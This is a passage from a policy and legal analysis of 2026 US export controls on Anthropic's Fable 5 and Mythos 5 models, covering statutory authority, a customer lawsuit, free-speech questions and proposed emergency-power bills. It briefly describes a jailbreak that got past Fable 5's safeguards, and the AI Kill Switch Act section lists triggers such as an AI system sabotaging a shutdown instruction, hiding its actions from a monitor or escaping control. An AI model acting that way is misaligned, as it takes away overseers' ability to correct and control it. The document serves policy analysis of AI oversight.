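Anthropic could have made a similar claim that the June letter was retaliation. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. But Hegseth did not sign the letter, and Commerce could point to Amazon's warning as another explanation for the letter's timing.

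### The process for emerging technologies

Congress wrote a procedure for technologies too new to be on the control list. Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code, the President leads a process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far each technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would stop it from spreading. The process must include a public comment period.

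The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on the technologies identified, either by publishing a rule or through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". The State Department must also propose each control to the groups of countries that coordinate export lists. If a group has not adopted the control after three years, officials decide whether the United States should keep it in place on its own.

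Lutnick's June letter relied on the power to set interim controls. One objection is that this power covers technology "identified" through the interagency process, and Kessler testified that the June decision had no interagency review. Commerce does not appear to have cited an earlier finding that covered the two models.

The department could reply that an interim control would be useless if officials had to finish months of public comment first. That is a reasonable argument for postponing the comments, but not for imposing the control before the departments had agreed that the models qualified. Even so, the statute does not specify the order of these steps in an urgent case, and under the FedEx standard any real ambiguity favors the government.

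A challenger might do better with another part of section 4817, under which the Secretary "may not control" exports described in section 1702(b). Those exports include information and informational materials, such as publications and films. If a model's answers count as informational materials, the challenger would have the kind of clear prohibition that FedEx lacked. But section 1702(b) has an exception for some materials controlled on national security grounds, and it is far from settled that a chatbot's answers resemble a publication.

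Using section 4817 also affects later license applications. These applications go through the usual interagency review, but the Operating Committee may settle disputes about emerging technology by majority vote instead of leaving them to its chair, so Defense, State and Energy could outvote Commerce.

### The rule on military intelligence

The letter's other legal basis was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which covers diversion to military intelligence. Under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, a letter can require a license only for "specific exports", and only if the risk concerns the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

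Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that Commerce has often sent is-informed letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China. But it is hard to see how every use of a model by every foreigner can be a "specific" export.

Commerce's partial answer is that the rule covers diversion, so it can apply to a sale to a harmless country if the buyer might pass the item on. A Russian officer can also open an account that appears to belong to a Norwegian. But Harvard Law Review notes that BIS itself has said potential access to technology is not a release of it, which makes it harder to treat every foreign account as an export.

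The regulation also requires BIS to review these applications with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a sale to Russian military intelligence, but read literally, the regulation would also have applied it to a Canadian hospital that wanted to use Fable 5.

These are strong objections, but a court might never rule on them, because the test in the FedEx case requires a violation of the statute, and misreading a regulation may not be enough.

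The letter's omission of the jailbreak could have hurt the government more. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported that Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity. Millett acknowledged an earlier decision under which a court reviewing an ultra vires claim may uphold an agency's action only for reasons the agency gave at the time. Commerce might therefore have had to defend the letter on the grounds of diversion alone.

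### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in Washington on June 23. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them directly. Legion described the harm in its complaint as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

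Legion claimed that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to block it in the meantime. The Administrative Procedure Act claim was probably the weakest, because section 4821 rules out ordinary review under that act.

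Legion had a better case for standing, the right to sue. A plaintiff needs an injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and it lost access because of the order. The government could have argued that Anthropic chose to cut off its American users too, but that choice would not explain the Canadian developers' loss.

Others may have standing to challenge a license that Commerce grants. Dong argues that competitors can sue over chip licenses that cost them sales, and that trade associations can sue on behalf of injured members. The same reasoning could let an AI developer challenge a license granted to a rival. The developer would still have to win under the FedEx standard.

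Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. No judge appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Courts sometimes still hear a dispute that ended too quickly to litigate if the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. Legion could have made this argument because Commerce had reserved the power to reimpose the requirement, but continuing the case would have been expensive, and Legion already had its model back.

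Legion's lawyers came from Spencer Fane, the firm that criticized the terms of the June 30 letter. In the firm's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of them complained that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The outcome suggests that Commerce can also impose a control, use it to bargain and withdraw it before any court rules.

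The developer may also agree to give up its right to sue. FedEx promised in its settlements with BIS not to seek judicial review of them. It is unclear whether Anthropic's undisclosed terms include a similar promise.

### Is an AI model speech?

The First Amendment could give a challenger a stronger claim, because Congress cannot remove free-speech rights by exempting an agency from ordinary review. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* argues that code is speech, AI models are code, and the government therefore may not control AI models, but each step of that argument needs more support.

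Two cases about encryption support the claim that code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, challenged the requirement to get a license before publishing it. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code, the version programmers read and write, is speech. An appeals panel upheld the result in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. Mark and Scher (2025) therefore warn in *Governing AI R&D* that *Bernstein* does not bind other courts.

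*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

It is less clear that model weights are code in this sense. Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Nobody writes weights by hand, and a person cannot read them as a programmer reads source code. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better claim to protection, because the researcher is using them to share knowledge.

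For hosted access, the dispute is about the model's outputs. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects text that people create with a model, though the model has no speech rights of its own. Readers have rights too, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for communist mail from abroad. The digital rights group EFF argues that free expression requires access to AI tools. The best plaintiffs would be Americans, because foreigners abroad generally cannot invoke the First Amendment.

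Even if a model or its answers are speech, the government may still regulate them. But requiring permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint, which courts treat with particular suspicion. The leading case on the necessary procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a cinema owner who showed a film without first submitting it to the state censors. The Supreme Court set three conditions for such a system:

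- the censor must go to court to stop the film and must prove that the law does not protect it
- any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing situation
- the court must decide promptly

Export licensing meets none of these conditions. The exporter has to apply, the 90-day limit has many exceptions, and BIS never has to go to court. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion found similar faults in the licensing of encryption source code. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system for AI models as an administrative prior restraint, but the system would need procedural safeguards that export law now lacks.

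The government answers that it regulates what a model does, not what anyone says with it. On this view, a model that hacks into a power station is acting as a tool, and restricting its export is not censorship just because it works through language. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may restrict conduct that includes some expression if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. If that test applies, *Freedman*'s strict conditions might not.

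This answer is convincing for an AI agent that carries out an attack itself. It is weaker for a model that explains a software flaw to a person, because the danger lies in the content of the explanation. The June order also covered tax advice and poetry, so it is hard to argue that it restricted no more speech than necessary.

The government's theory would not excuse it from having standards either. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court relaxed the *Freedman* conditions for park permits that did not depend on what anyone planned to say, but it still required adequate standards to guide officials and effective review by a court. A private letter without criteria would have trouble meeting the first requirement, and section 4821 makes the second hard to meet.

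### When the evidence is secret

Section 4817 lets officials use classified information to identify a technology. At least half the members of an outside advisory committee should hold security clearances so that they can see this information. But the section does not provide for giving the affected company even an outline of it.

Courts have required more in other national security cases. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, because the order took away property it already owned.

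An exporter's claim is weaker, since courts have long held that nobody has a constitutional right to trade abroad. A company that loses a service it already sells or has already paid for has a better argument than a first-time applicant. Mark and Scher recommend that regulators define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

An agency that relies on classified evidence needs other ways to let the affected party respond. In a 2012 case about Al Haramain, a charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. The charity still lost, because the court thought neither step would have changed the result.

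For an AI model, officials might write in the summary that they believe a customer who joined in May works for a foreign military, without explaining why. The developer could then check its logs and close the account. A summary that mentions only "diversion risks" would be useless because the developer could not respond to it.

A lawyer with a security clearance can test the evidence but usually cannot discuss it with the client, and so may miss an innocent explanation that one of the developer's engineers would spot at once. Showing technical evidence to an engineer with a clearance would help more. A judge can also read the evidence privately, but then hears only the government's account of it.

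Commercial secrets are easier to handle because courts routinely let a rival's outside lawyers and experts, but not its own staff, read confidential documents. Outside court, the 2018 Act generally requires Commerce to keep license applications confidential unless the Secretary finds that releasing the information is in the national interest. A foreign customer would not normally see the file, but Commerce could still say whether the problem was the model, its safeguards or the customer.

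## What would a fast, evidence-based system look like?

Most published responses to the June controls call for a new law from Congress, and several come from people who oppose licensing AI models at all. The responses differ mainly on whether officials should review a model before its release or intervene only in an emergency. Two House bills introduced on July 23 would give officials emergency powers over AI models, and one would also require safety plans, incident reports and audits. Neither bill contains a procedure for deciding which foreign customers may use a model.

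### The proposals since June

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes starting with measures that need no new law. The Commerce Department would publish criteria for restricting a model under Executive Order 14409, and Congress would later write them into statute so that the next administration could not drop them on its own. The criteria would cover which abilities trigger a review, when a flaw counts as an emergency rather than an ordinary bug, how much notice the developer gets, and how the developer can appeal. BIS could restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI.

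The Atlantic Council proposes requiring a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" for any emergency order. Officials would have to send the finding to committees in both chambers of Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The harm test seems too strict. It would have prevented the shutdown, because nobody had shown in June that the jailbreak had hurt anyone, but it would also stop officials from acting on a dangerous jailbreak that no attacker had used yet.

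Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants a new agency with its own statute. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a 30-day review before each release and a 72-hour review for urgent threats. The agency would match its response to the problem. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a model that gave moderate help to attackers might need narrower access and better logs. The agency would temporarily restrict access if users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, and would reserve emergency orders for acute threats.

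Sexton goes further and would keep a model that fails its review off the market. The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict any model, including an open one, but might let Congress override the decision. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have a regulator set safety standards that could only get stricter, with an emergency power for unanticipated threats.

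Anthropic had asked for something similar days before the June 12 letter. It called on governments to stop or at least discourage companies from releasing models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, according to *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, which opposes licensing. Transformer agreed with Anthropic that the government should have this power but called the June decision entirely arbitrary.

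Nearly all these proposals are about releasing a model to anyone, so they treat a bank in Brazil much like a bank in Ohio. Export licensing also requires deciding which foreign recipients to trust, and most of the proposals barely cover that.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to give help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The Secretary could limit an order to certain people or kinds of access, and so could bar foreign customers without affecting Americans.

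The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the bill to a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below it.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. The order would have to describe the risk and state what would end it. It would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding each time.

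A developer could request a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have to show the developer all the information it relied on and prove that the evidence was adequate. This process would give developers much better terms than Anthropic had in June, but it would not be fast. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on June 12, Commerce could have taken until July 12 to decide, 12 days after the actual controls ended. Commerce would have had 14 days to answer a separate request to cancel the order.

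Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Legion's claim that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers would therefore have failed at once. Courts could review a final order in the ordinary way, including for arbitrariness, a ground the 2018 Act rules out for export controls.

The bill also contains a loophole that lets the Secretary avoid producing a technical assessment. The finding must include one if the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, and the assessment must use those methods, but the section on emergency orders does not require the Secretary to publish any.

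The main technical dispute of June could also recur under this bill. Anthropic's best evidence was that weaker models, including a Chinese open one, could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. The bill's exclusion for public information counts only sources other than general-purpose AI models, so a Secretary could argue that the Chinese model was irrelevant, even though help that anyone can get from a free model is arguably "publicly available".

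The act would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's June letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, which Commerce could argue is a different ground. The clause would also do little about informal pressure, because it makes unauthorized restrictions unenforceable and the request to OpenAI was never enforceable.

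The bill relies on published safety plans and audits for routine oversight. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed private verifier. Sexton objects that the bill would not require anyone, public or private, to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

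### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act to require large AI providers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The Homeland Security Secretary could order these steps through the department's cybersecurity agency after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

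The bill's trigger is an incident that has already happened outside testing, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The list does not include jailbreaks, and Amazon's work on Fable 5 would probably count as testing. The bill therefore targets systems that escape control and would be little use against foreign spies.

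A provider would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The provider could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill sets no expiry date, so the order would stay in force unless the court or the department lifted it.

The emergency powers in these bills and proposals differ considerably:

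| Proposal | What triggers an order | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary | None |
| Atlantic Council | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | BIS, after a CAISI finding | 30 days, renewable with new evidence |
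| Rasser | A credible, acute threat | A new agency | 72-hour review, then a written decision within 30 days |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Kill Switch Act does not appear to have had a floor vote. Representative Ted Lieu, one of the Kill Switch Act's two sponsors, said in August that Congress needed to pass it this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

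Other AI bills have made little progress in Congress. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any bill not passed by the end of Congress's term in early January will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

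### Objections and replies

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only on physical goods. Inspectors can track a machine by its serial number and visit the factory that bought it, but a hosted model has no storage site to visit. Users can disguise their location, and an American can pass the model's answers to a foreigner.

This is a strong argument against controls based on nationality, and the events of June support it. But a provider can still control access through its servers. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide within hours, which nobody could do with exported machine tools. A license could require the provider to verify users of the most dangerous functions and report suspicious accounts. Some users would still get around these checks, so the value of the checks depends on whether they stop enough dangerous users.

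The Cato Institute objects to requiring approval before release, because an agency with that power would tend to favor the companies it regulates and punish those out of political favor. It says the risk of retaliation is higher for a product that people use to express themselves. Cato still considers the present arrangement worse in some ways than formal licensing, under which the agency would at least have to give reasons and allow an appeal. It wants Congress to pass clear rules limited to significant risks.

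Rasser replies that the June decision was itself a case of capture, since a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a shutdown without independent checking. Rasser would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, limit their moves to industry, fund the agency from taxes rather than fees, and require Congress to renew it periodically. These are sensible protections, but Rasser's claim that any such agency would carry less risk of capture than the present system is too strong. A permanent agency could gradually come to favor large developers through rules that only they could afford to follow, which would be harder to notice than a private report to a cabinet secretary.

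Some critics suspect that Anthropic would benefit from licensing. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes David Sacks's accusation that the company practices "regulatory capture" by spreading fear, and suggests that the June episode may have helped its strategy. Anthropic's motives are a reason to keep it from writing the criteria, but they don't show that the criteria are a bad idea. The article ends by asking Congress for clear standards under civilian control.

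Reviews before release could also slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Rasser answers that developers already spend the last month before launch testing their models, so a government review could run at the same time. Companies can also plan for a scheduled review. This argument is convincing if the agency meets its deadline. Rasser also predicts that certification would attract foreign buyers, as a federal security program did for cloud services sold to American agencies. That comparison is weaker, since a review by American security officials may itself make foreign governments wary of a product.

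The hardest objection to answer is that a law can set a deadline for a test that no one knows how to do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the most important requirements in one blueprint for federal AI rules, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The best reply is to begin with narrower questions, many of which testers can already answer, such as whether a reported jailbreak lets Fable 5 do something that named competitors can't.

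### One procedure assembled from the parts

The procedure in the table below combines ideas from this year's proposals and from older controls on encryption, satellites and nuclear technology, but nobody has proposed this exact version. It applies to exports, not to sales within the United States.

| Part | How it would work | Support | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | Commerce publishes the level of dangerous ability that requires a license and reviews it every three months | Atlantic Council | The executive order uses a classified benchmark, and the FRONTIER Act uses compute |
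| Technical file | The developer submits all test results, safeguards, security measures and planned customers 30 days before launch | Rasser and Sexton favor review before release | Cato Institute opposes it |
| Independent test | CAISI, or an outside tester it assigns, signs and dates its findings | Atlantic Council, Rasser | The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that methods for severe risks are ready |
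| General license | Covers hosted access in listed countries, the developer's own staff and allied governments' testers | Encryption, nuclear and European rules | R Street Institute doubts that providers can tell who their users are |
| Individual review | Covers copies of closed weights, versions with fewer safeguards, and sensitive government buyers | Existing export practice | R Street rejects export controls for hosted models |
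| Deadline | 30 days for a new model | Rasser | Sexton warns that government agencies can take years |
| Written reasons | Published, with a classified annex if necessary | Atlantic Council, Cato, Rasser | The White House has kept its framework private |
| Conditions | Chosen from a published list, with monitoring for as long as access lasts | Rasser's graduated responses | Officials would lose bargaining power |
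| Appeal | A prompt hearing, then a court | Center for American Progress, Cato, FRONTIER Act | The 2018 Act rules out ordinary court review |
| Emergency order | Takes effect at once, lapses after 72 hours unless the tester confirms the threat, and lasts 30 days at most without new evidence | Adapted from Rasser and the Atlantic Council | The FRONTIER Act allows longer orders |

A developer with a general license can serve every customer who meets the conditions without asking again. It can also strengthen its safeguards without a new license, but it has to report any change that weakens them. If officials miss the 30-day deadline, hosted access under the general license goes ahead. An application to export a copy of the weights goes to a named senior official instead, because nobody can take back an exported copy.

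The 72-hour limit differs from Rasser's plan, in which the agency checks the threat before issuing a temporary order. It seems better to let officials act at once if someone may be attacking a hospital network, and then require proof quickly. But a false alarm can still shut down a model for three days.

Commerce could do much of this without Congress. It could publish the coverage test, general license, deadlines and reasons under the 2018 Act, and it could promise to let its emergency orders expire. But Congress would have to give CAISI the power to demand access, let courts review the decisions properly, and stop a later Secretary from abandoning the promises. Congress would also need to settle whether foreign use of a hosted model is an export, because otherwise the procedure for hosted access could rest on an invalid legal theory.

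### The June case, day by day

The procedure would have started a month before Fable 5 went on sale. In the table, the emergency order begins at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, when Lutnick's letter arrived.

| Date | What happened | Under the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| May 10 | Testing before launch, with no export application | Anthropic submits its file, and CAISI starts measuring both models and their competitors |
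| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launch | Fable 5 has a general license for listed countries. Foreign Mythos customers have individual licenses or are waiting for them |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive calls the Treasury Secretary | Amazon sends its prompts and results to CAISI and Anthropic |
| June 12 | A letter without technical reasons, then a worldwide shutdown | Officials either wait for the test or issue an emergency order that describes the suspected ability |
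| June 14 | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington | Congress has the order and the evidence so far |
| June 15 | Talks with Commerce begin | CAISI reports by 5:21 p.m., or the order lapses |
| June 26 | About 100 American organizations get Mythos 5 back | They never lost it |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls | See below |

Rasser points out that an emergency review only has to check one claim against results CAISI already holds, so the agency would not have had to evaluate Fable 5 from scratch over a weekend. The testers would repeat Amazon's prompts, then give several weaker models the same tasks with the same number of attempts and the same hints.

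If Anthropic's later comparison was right, those models would have matched Fable 5, and the order would have ended by June 15. Customers would have had Fable 5 back about two weeks sooner. Anthropic would still have had to fix the weakness, but could have done so while the model was on sale.

If CAISI had instead found that the jailbreak gave users most of Mythos 5's hacking ability, the order would have continued, though officials could have limited it to the affected functions or to unverified users. Anthropic would have trained its classifier and CAISI would have tested it, as they did in reality, and Fable 5 might have returned in full no earlier than June 30. But Anthropic would have known from the start what the classifier had to achieve, and Commerce could not have asked for promises about future models in return.

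Under either result, the vetted American users of Mythos 5 would have kept their access. They already had a model with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new and was no reason to cut them off.

The earlier dispute over the South Korean telecommunications company would have been an ordinary licensing case. Anthropic would have applied before giving the company Mythos 5, and officials could have refused that one customer because of its suspected ties to China. They would have needed intelligence about those ties, which no test of the model could provide. They would also have needed intelligence, rather than model tests, to assess the report that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

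Officials would also have needed judgment if the comparison had given a mixed result, for example if weaker models had found the same flaws but needed ten times as many attempts. They would have had to decide whether keeping that advantage from attackers justified interrupting a service used by hospitals. A published threshold narrows that decision but does not make it automatic.

### Where it could still go wrong

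Seventy-two hours may be too short. CAISI could afford only about 22 experts on its 2026 budget, and a report could arrive during a holiday or while they were testing another company's launch. A dangerous model might then return because the testers had run out of time. Tired testers might also confirm a threat they had not properly checked, since nobody wants to be responsible for letting the order lapse.

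A competitor could misuse the emergency route by filing alarming reports whenever a rival launched a model. The agency could require each report to include prompts that others can repeat, and publish how many reports it had rejected. That would discourage careless claims, but not a competitor that had found a real but minor flaw and wanted officials to exaggerate it.

The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement, and suggests that the threshold for a review should not depend on what they volunteer. A compulsory technical file would partly solve this, because a company could not avoid scrutiny by staying silent. It could still avoid looking for problems that it would have to report, so the agency would need to choose and run some tests itself.

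Finally, officials could ignore the procedure. They limited GPT-5.6 with a request, and a company that depends on government goodwill may agree to another one even if it has a license. Congress could require officials to report every such request within a few days. Lawmakers would then know about the requests, though a developer might still find it wiser to comply.

### Who should decide?

BIS could issue the licenses and CAISI could test the models. The Atlantic Council favors this arrangement, which would be the quickest to set up because BIS already has the power to license exports and CAISI already tests models under agreements with developers. But both bodies answer to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter. The law would need to stop senior officials from changing CAISI's findings, and BIS would need to send fewer decisions to top officials.

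A new agency would be more independent if Congress gave its leaders fixed terms and its own budget. Rasser would build it around CAISI's staff and eventually have allied countries recognize its tests, starting with the ten governments in an existing network for AI measurement. An allied tester's result could save weeks of duplicate work. But creating the agency would take time. Congress has not yet passed even the much smaller bill from the House Science Committee (2026), which would give CAISI a legal basis inside its parent agency. A new agency would also need to work with BIS or take over some of its powers, and the two agencies might disagree about which was responsible for a given model.

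The FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would not provide this independence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill does to establish the office. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and would have to consult that official before an emergency order, but could ignore the advice.

Accredited private testers could add staff faster than the government can hire them. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI, supports the FRONTIER Act because it would create a competitive market for testing firms. The bill would require these firms to be independent of the AI industry, but developers would still choose and pay them. The bill would also protect the testers from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. That might attract more firms, but it would also give them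 less reason to be careful.

Private firms also can't decide an export application alone. They could test whether a jailbreak works, but they would not normally know whether a customer in Malaysia is working for a foreign army. ARI would let accredited firms assist with testing while the government made every binding decision. That division of work suits export licensing whichever agency issues the license.

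For the next year or two, the only realistic choice is probably for BIS to issue the licenses and CAISI to test the models, because this could begin without waiting for Congress. During busy periods, CAISI could assign work to private testers and pay them itself. The case for a new agency would be much stronger if Commerce published its criteria and then ignored them, or if senior officials overruled the testers without giving reasons.
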